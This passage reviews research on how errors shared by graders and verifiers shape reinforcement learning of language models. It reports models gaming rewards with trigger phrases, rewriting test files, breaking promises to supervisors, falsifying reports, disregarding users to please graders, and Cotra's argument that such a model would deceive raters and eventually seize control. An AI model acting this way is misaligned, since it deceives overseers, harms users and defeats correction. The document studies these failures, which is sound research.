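Random errors and systematic rejections of correct answers did fairly little harm. A model can learn to avoid whatever gets its correct answers rejected. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

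Systematically accepting wrong answers did much more harm, but how much depended on the trigger. With "Certainly", the models mostly opened with the word and then worked through the sum as before. They stopped improving once nearly every response contained it, because all the responses in a group then earned a reward of 1 and none was above average. With "python", the models wrote code that looked like Python and made up its output. Training rewarded this way of answering even though it led to wrong results, and the models lost the ability they had started with.

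Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's conditional advantage to predict which triggers are dangerous. Conditional advantage is the average advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, as scored by a perfect verifier. A positive value means responses with the trigger are right more often than other responses to the same question. The researchers then trained a model on each of about 60 three-word phrases. The table gives four examples.

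| Phrase that the verifier accepts | Responses with it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases were about equally misleading, but one was twice as common at the start of training. The policy stopped using "let me verify" before its bonus could build up. With "reason step by", it learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. So the outcome depends partly on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and performed about as well as it did with a perfect verifier.

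The verifier's error rate before training poorly predicted how well the models did. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier tolerate nearly right answers only above or only below the correct value, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, yet the models did worse, especially OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably pushes the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate, which a random error of the same size would not do.

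Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain mathematically why the starting point matters. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts contribute to each update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers, so a larger share pushes the policy harder towards producing more of them. Correct answers can counteract this if learning to produce them also moves the policy away from the wrong ones. In a small simulation, accuracy rose along with the reward when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong.

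These triggers and starting shares were artificial, but real verifiers have produced similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that Zhao and colleagues trained with a language model as the judge. The judge tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

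### Errors the policy can't trigger

A wrong entry in an answer key is an error shared by every response to that question, but it doesn't reward a phrase or format that would work on other questions. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examined how much such errors harm training. Earlier work had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers to mathematics problems did almost as well as one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang looked at 20 of these "wrong" answers and found that eight were right. They then checked the whole set with GPT-5 and by hand and removed 16.4% of it, leaving 12,769 problems.

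Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over five tests, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was wrong.

A policy can exploit these errors to some extent, although Gupta and Joshi count them among those it can't. The wrong answers came from the same model that Zhu and Kang trained. Because the model already tended to make those mistakes, it earned 149% more reward on them than on the correct answers during training. It couldn't learn a trick that worked across questions, but it could apply the faulty reasoning behind its answers to other questions. Cai and colleagues' correction for random errors didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates.

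Errors by human annotators also made models less accurate. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. They trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and the corrected examples. Models trained on the originals were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a corrected test set. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of crowdsourced datasets, because its errors came from annotators and were not added on purpose. But the comparison doesn't show how many of the mistakes were alike, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from shared misunderstandings and how much from isolated slips.

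A shared error can also be nearly harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a programming benchmark whose tests accept some faulty programs. Training with these tests gave a reward 8.37 points higher than stricter tests gave. But accuracy on new problems barely changed, and the policy didn't produce more of the faulty programs over 800 steps.

### Two graders with opposite habits

Suppose grader A adds 0.2 to answers with bulleted lists, grader B subtracts 0.2 from them, and each grades a random half of the prompts. If four of the eight answers to every prompt contain lists, the bias puts those answers 0.1 above the mean when A is grading and 0.1 below it when B is. These biases cancel over many prompts. A policy that always writes lists gains 0.2 from A and loses 0.2 to B, so its average bias is zero, the same as for a policy that never writes them.

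If A grades the programming questions and B the travel questions, the policy can write lists for programming and plain paragraphs for travel. It then earns 0.2 on half of the prompts and loses nothing on the others, an average gain of 0.1. The graders are the same as before, but the prompt now indicates which one will grade the response. The same would happen with a single reward model trained on both graders' choices, because it could learn a different preference for each topic.

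Models similarly recognized prolific writers in question-answering datasets, but in reinforcement learning the clue to the rater's identity is in the prompt. Assigning raters at random removes this clue, though specialist questions will usually still go to raters who know the field.

Graders' opposite habits rarely cancel out exactly. If A grades 60% of the prompts and B 40%, lists earn an average bonus of 0.04, and training will favor lists if they don't lower the reward in other ways.

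Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common a habit must be among graders before it matters. They varied how often the verifier rewarded the trigger, since a policy would get that reward only some of the time if each response went to a random grader and only some graders had the habit. When the verifier accepted "python" every time, both models collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. Rewarding "Certainly" less often also reduced the damage.

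Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to the trigger's conditional advantage being too low. But Egashira and colleagues calculate conditional advantage from a perfect verifier's scores, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty verifier rewards the trigger. A simpler explanation is that solving the sums eventually earns more reward. A model that is right 85% of the time would lose reward by switching to a trick that works half the time. On tasks the model rarely solves, an error shared by only half the graders might be enough to teach it the trick.

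### Averaging several graders

Averaging several graders' scores should work like recruiting more annotators, which reduces errors that differ between people but not errors they share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with ensembles of five reward models. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and trained each copy five times on the same human preferences. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But their scores agreed less on responses from a policy trained against one of them, especially if the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Much of what the policy had learned to produce was therefore specific to one reward model.

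An ensemble of reward models reduces this. In one test, a language model wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, and either a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best. Summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models from the same pretraining run and 90% for five from different runs. The judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences, as a judge. Ensembles again showed larger gains than single models, but PaLM 2's ratings revealed more cases in which further training made the policy worse.

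The ensembles didn't correct errors that all five models shared. In one set of preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward came from entailment classifiers, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers, much as in the experiments by Roit and colleagues.

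The lists are particularly informative because the raters showed no preference for them, so simple statistics on the preference data, like those that exposed the artifacts in SNLI, would not have revealed a problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when the policy's responses move away from the reward models' training examples. Reward models with the same design and data can therefore develop a shared error even when the people who provided the labels have no shared habit behind it.

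Later methods have mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models, describes methods that put several output layers on one shared model, methods that add small trainable parts to a common model, and methods that average the parameters of several reward models. The members of such ensembles have much in common, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that this limits which errors the ensembles can correct.

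Panels of judge models have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they were worth only about two independent votes. In the formula used for Xin's groups, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.44, or about 2.3 votes, so adding more judges of the same kind would achieve almost nothing. More sophisticated ways to combine the nine judges closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have not yet tested them in reinforcement learning.

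### Checking from outside

When all the graders share an error, no one can detect it from the training record alone. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a case where every answer the verifier accepts is correct with one where some accepted answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the policy learns the same things and the records are identical. No program that has only the record can tell them apart. The five votes on SNLI's labels had a similar limit, since a mistake that all five people made looked like agreement.

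Moya and colleagues showed how large the hidden error can become with a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, and the model had already trained on examples that copied such hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The design made copying the hint very easy to discover, so the size of the failure is weak evidence of what would happen in ordinary training.

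The researchers then audited accepted answers to check whether they were really correct, and adjusted the training to reduce the number of wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Egashira and colleagues had a similar but weaker result when they replaced the faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier every tenth step overcame most of the damage from "Certainly", but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger while they learned to solve the problems.

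Both remedies depend on a source of correct judgments. A program can provide these for arithmetic and digit replacement, but the auditors of open-ended answers are usually people or other models, and if they share the error, they will confirm it.

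## Whether shared errors produce a policy that follows the grader

A policy that opens every answer with "Certainly" because a verifier accepts the word has learned a single exploit specific to that verifier. Shared errors might instead produce a grader-tracking policy, which predicts what its grader will reward. Whether it behaved well on a new task would then depend on what it predicted the grader would reward.

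### One strategy for every task

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (Cotra, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that trains a model, Alex, on human feedback across a very wide range of tasks until it can do scientific research on its own. The people who rate Alex make systematic errors. They hold some false beliefs, respond to charm, and underestimate rare disasters. Where these errors affect the ratings, Alex gets more reward for doing what the raters will approve of than for being honest. Cotra argues that if the Catholic Church had trained such a model in the 1400s, the model would probably have gotten more reward by lying about heliocentrism.

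Cotra expects Alex to do this knowingly. It would understand its raters at least as well as an English student who knows how a professor's political views affect the grades. She calls this "playing the training game". (The essay goes on to argue that such a model would eventually try to seize control from people, which is a further step.)

Shared errors matter to this argument because anyone who knows people well can predict them, unlike a rater's random slips. For example, many people wrongly believe that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, and raters who share this belief will reward a policy for agreeing with them. The wording of the question doesn't reveal which answer they want, so the policy has to know something about people.

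Cotra doesn't think better raters would solve the problem, because Alex would then look for whatever those raters miss. She argues that honesty could at best tie with playing the training game, and only if training contained no situation in which Alex could see that deception would earn more reward. Some people had suggested to her that honest strategies might be simpler or more natural for a neural network to learn. She replies that it is "dangerous and brittle" to count on training that is powerful enough to produce Alex but favors honesty even when honesty consistently earns less reward.

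Alex is hypothetical, and Cotra assumes that its developers take only basic safety measures. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, make a similar argument about current models. Tracking the grader's preferences helps a model score well in many environments, so they expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on it more. More varied training tasks may not help, because a policy that predicts its grader correctly earns high reward on those too.

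Suppose, for illustration, that training includes 50 equally common kinds of task. In each, the graders overrate something different, and a response that exploits this earns an extra 0.3 reward. A trick that works on only one kind of task adds 0.3 / 50 = 0.006 per prompt on average. A policy that predicts what the graders overrate, and is right half the time, gains an average of 0.15 per prompt, as much as 25 separate tricks.

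But a policy that has learned all 50 tricks earns 0.3, twice as much as the one that guesses, and long training on a fixed set of tasks gives it time to learn them. The guessing policy would do better on a 51st kind of task, but training doesn't reward performance on tasks it doesn't include. If the graders overrate the same thing, such as length, in all 50 kinds of task, one trick earns the full 0.3 everywhere and knowledge of the grader adds nothing.

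The argument therefore requires errors that graders share but that vary between tasks in ways one could predict by knowing the graders. False beliefs meet this requirement much better than a preference for long answers or bulleted lists. Even then, a policy might learn a simpler rule than following the grader, because giving the answer most people would give will also please raters who share popular misconceptions.

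### Tricks that need no grader

The dataset case is a reason to expect a policy to learn rules simpler than a model of the grader. Hundreds of SNLI workers shared habits, and models exploited those habits by associating labels with words and sentence lengths, without needing to represent the workers. These rules even worked to some extent on MultiNLI, which had different workers and mostly different kinds of text. So a policy whose tricks carry over to a new task doesn't necessarily have a model of the grader.

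A policy could likewise end up with a collection of separate tricks. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls such a collection a "kludge" and gives the examples of hard-coding answers to test cases and flattering the user. A kludge that fitted its training tasks perfectly would behave the same on those tasks as a policy that pursued reward, so we couldn't distinguish the two from the training record.

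Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) questions another step. It concerns policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which use the reward to strengthen or weaken whatever processes in the network produced a response. Training can strengthen any process that happened to work, whether or not it involves thinking about reward. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza.

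This is a good reply to the claim that training on reward makes reward a model's goal by definition. It is less effective against the idea of a grader-tracking policy, which only has to predict what the grader will accept, whatever the policy's ultimate goal. Turner has also given up his argument that a network was unlikely to come to value reward early in training, before it knew what reward was, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

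In a blog post, the AI safety organization Redwood Research uses "reward-seeking" only to describe which actions a model favors, without making claims about its internal mechanisms. Under this definition, the dispute is about how models behave in conditions that training didn't cover, which experiments can test.

### Cheating on new tasks

If training on exploitable tasks produces a general strategy, a model should also cheat on tasks it hasn't trained on. To test this, researchers in 2024 built eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which a dishonest or unhelpful answer scored highest, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four of the sets. In one set, a user states an opinion and asks whether the model shares it, and agreeing earns the point. In each of 15 rounds, the model answered each question five times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answers.

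On the other four sets, the model then cheated 2.6 times as often as before. The rate rose by 19 percentage points on questions about code, where the model had to choose between a good program that fails one faulty test and a series of if-else statements that passes every test. It rose by only 1 point on a set in which the model sorts someone's email and can hide a complaint about its own conduct.

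The model's private reasoning also referred more often to what the other person believed and how somebody would evaluate its answer. The model might have been starting to represent the grader, but a simpler rule could also explain the results. In the code questions, the model reads that tests will decide its score, so it could just choose the option that the prompt links to a high score.

In a related experiment, the researchers trained the model only on answers that agreed with the user's opinion. Its score rose on all the other sets except code and email, which resembled the training questions least. The clues the classifiers relied on had also carried over best to similar data, from SNLI to MultiNLI but not to JOCI. Training on four sets in the earlier experiment did affect the code questions, which agrees with Cotra's point that variety matters, although the comparison is rough because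 the training methods differed. In all of these experiments, at least half of the training questions were exploitable, a much larger share than in most real training.

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used supervised learning instead. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and two Qwen3 models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on short, harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. No grader rewarded the models during training. The models went on to cheat in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. When they could write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that maximized their reward.

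A list of verbal tricks can't easily explain the preference for ignorant graders, because the model has to connect a grader's ignorance with its own chances of scoring well. But GPT-4.1 also fantasized about establishing a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands, which would not please any likely grader. The models may instead have learned to act like the kind of character who cheats. Pretraining text contains plenty of information about such characters, and they would naturally prefer an ignorant grader. Taylor and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want to see it confirmed with more realistic tasks and training.

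In *Countdown-Code* (2026), one of two studies that have used reinforcement learning on code, models trained on a toy task also cheated on HumanEval and LeetCode, two collections of programming problems. They cheated less often on LeetCode, probably because its problems are harder and cheating on them is more difficult. During training, the models started to cheat at about the time their real performance stopped improving or began to fall.

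*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on exploitable coding environments and tested it on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass these tests only by cheating, so the pass rate is a clean measure of cheating. Two versions of the model had first gone through training meant to give them good values, but they still cheated. However, these are all coding tasks graded by automatic tests, and a habit of writing code to fit the tests works on every one of them. The results can be explained without assuming that the model has any idea who wrote the tests or why.

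A 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, which Højmark and colleagues mention as a forerunner of their own, is harder to explain as a collection of tricks. The researchers trained a model on invented documents about the preferences of reward models, and then trained it to exploit some of those preferences. It also exploited others that it had only read about, so it must have used what it had learned about reward models. This shows that a grader-tracking policy is possible, but not that ordinary training produces one, because the researchers supplied the knowledge and deliberately taught the model to use it.

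### Changing what the grader wants

A more decisive test keeps the task the same and changes the grader. Suppose graders rewarded bulleted lists throughout training. Without giving any further rewards, researchers then lead the policy to believe that its grader wants one format and its user another, swap the two preferences in a second version, and see what the policy writes in each.

| What the policy follows | Grader wants lists, user wants paragraphs | Grader wants paragraphs, user wants lists |
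|---|---|---|
| A fixed habit of writing lists | Lists | Lists |
| The user | Paragraphs | Lists |
| The grader | Lists | Paragraphs |

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a test of this kind on programming tasks. They chose style questions with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or whether to build a list with a loop or a shorter expression called a comprehension.

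The easiest way to tell a model what its grader prefers is to put it in the prompt, but models can recognize this as a test. In one of the researchers' examples, a model reasoned that it should choose the user's style because graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They fine-tuned one copy on about 9,000 invented articles, memos and forum posts about a grader that prefers comprehensions and users who prefer loops, and a second copy on about as many documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how an AI model behaved, so that the copies had no behavior to imitate.

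The test needs documents in which the grader's and the user's preferences conflict. In an early version, the documents covered only one party's preference, and the test failed on models whose loyalties the researchers already knew. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and started using comprehensions.

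Let R₁ be the share of programs with comprehensions when the grader prefers them and R₂ the share when the user does. The researchers measure the difference in log-odds:

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

The measure is zero for a fixed habit, positive for a policy that follows the grader, and negative for one that follows the user. Log-odds make it easier to compare a feature that is rare at the start with one that is common.

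They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. In the grader-pleasing version, the share of comprehensions changed by 81 percentage points when the grader and the users swapped preferences. The exception was the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four groups of tasks. They attribute this to weak training of that version, and also found that gpt-oss-120b already favored the grader before this training.

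They then applied the method to four checkpoints saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and left out safety training. Averaged over 14 groups of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint, whether the other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on two of the four main groups of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

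Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completed tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise and the gap calculated from those shares.

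| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Learning that the grader rewarded completion barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke its promise, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed the rate a great deal. One would expect this from a model that already assumed that only completion counted. The documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general, since both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate. The late checkpoint also showed a large gap between the two sets of documents on a second task, in which it could falsify regulatory reports.

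These results don't fit a policy that has only learned a collection of fixed tricks. The documents gave the late checkpoint no reward or practice, yet its behavior changed along with its beliefs about the grader. The main reservation is how general the finding is, since it comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed the models in other ways.

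Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another group had trained to cheat on coding tasks by rewriting the test files. Averaged over the three parties opposed to the grader, swapping the preferences changed the share of comprehensions by 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original. The documents were about OpenAI's grader, which may have less effect on a model from another company. Højmark and colleagues point out that the documents never mention these exploits, so a narrow habit of editing test files can't explain why the cheating model responded more to which style the grader preferred.

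This result also goes against the arithmetic of the 50 tasks. Editing the test file earns reward wherever the flaw exists, so a policy that has learned to do it gains little from knowing more about the grader. gpt-oss-120b became much more responsive to the grader anyway. Perhaps it already associated cheating on tests with wanting to satisfy the grader, much as Taylor and colleagues' models went from small cheats to preferring ignorant graders. Kimi K2.5 changed far less, so the size of the effect seems to vary by model.

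The changed-grader test is also limited because Højmark and colleagues gave the model the grader's preference, which a policy that follows the grader would have to work out for itself. A model that uses what it knows about graders may still be bad at discovering their mistakes when it hasn't been told about them.

### Reasoning about the grader

The reasoning models write before they answer offers some evidence on whether they try to work out what the grader wants. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI reported that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how someone might reward, grade or oversee them as capabilities-focused training continued. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this "metagaming" and saw it increase in alignment tests, capability tests and games.

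*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is skeptical of the researchers' transcripts. One comes from a test of whether models understand their own situation, where thinking about tests and training is a natural way to answer. Thinking about what a hidden test might check is also an honest way to write better code. The paper also quotes the researchers' statement that successful cheating remained very rare across the training environments over the same period. If models had come to think about graders mainly because it helped them exploit mistakes, one would expect more successful cheating.

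Still, some of the behavior is hard to see as honest diligence. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for an odd number, a block of metadata reveals that the grader rewards even ones, and a late o3 checkpoint disregards the user. They chose this example because it is striking. Across their tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%, so written reasoning doesn't reveal every case. The models also sometimes searched for the grading script and read it. Doing so can show what a grader rewards, although looking for a file named "grader" could itself be a trick that had worked before.

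Researchers can look for grader awareness in a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward. This is the most direct evidence that a model uses its representation of the grader to earn reward, though the intervention could also lower performance for other reasons.

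### What the 2018 classifiers lacked

The classifiers trained on SNLI received two sentences and no information about who had labeled them. Geva and colleagues gave BERT writer identifiers, but it could learn what an identifier predicted only from that writer's examples, so the identifiers didn't help with new writers. A current language model told that a strict chemistry teacher will grade its answer can use what it has learned about teachers in general, even though that teacher has never graded it.

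Such models also have information about how developers train them. In 2022, Cotra thought GPT-3 had little understanding of its own situation, because it couldn't consistently predict text about its own design and training. In a transcript from the promise experiment, the late o3 checkpoint writes that graders usually check whether the tests pass, then makes the promise and breaks it.

This weakens the reply from the dataset case. A classifier could easily learn rules about single words, but it would have had to learn a model of the labelers from the labels alone. A pretrained model already contains that information before reinforcement learning begins, so predicting what the grader wants may also be an easy rule for it to learn. Training only has to make it use the information more often.

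But a model doesn't always use what it has learned. BERT could probably tell subjects from objects, yet it relied on word overlap because that shortcut failed on so few of MultiNLI's training pairs. Similarly, a policy would come to rely on what it has learned about graders only if doing so earned more reward than fixed tricks on enough of its training tasks. This would depend on the mix of tasks and the kind of errors, as in the example with 50 tasks.

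None of these experiments varied whether the graders' errors were shared. Højmark and colleagues found more grader-following later in a training run and after training on exploitable tests, but either result could come from reinforcement learning in general, or from what the models had read about reinforcement learning. Researchers could isolate the effect of shared errors by training three copies of a model with graders that are wrong equally often. The first copy's graders would make random errors, the second's would all overrate the same feature on every task, and the third's would share false beliefs whose effects differ from task to task. All three copies would take the changed-grader test. If the argument from shared errors is right, the copy whose graders share false beliefs should follow the new grader most closely, and the copy whose graders err at random should change no more than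 it would after training with accurate graders.
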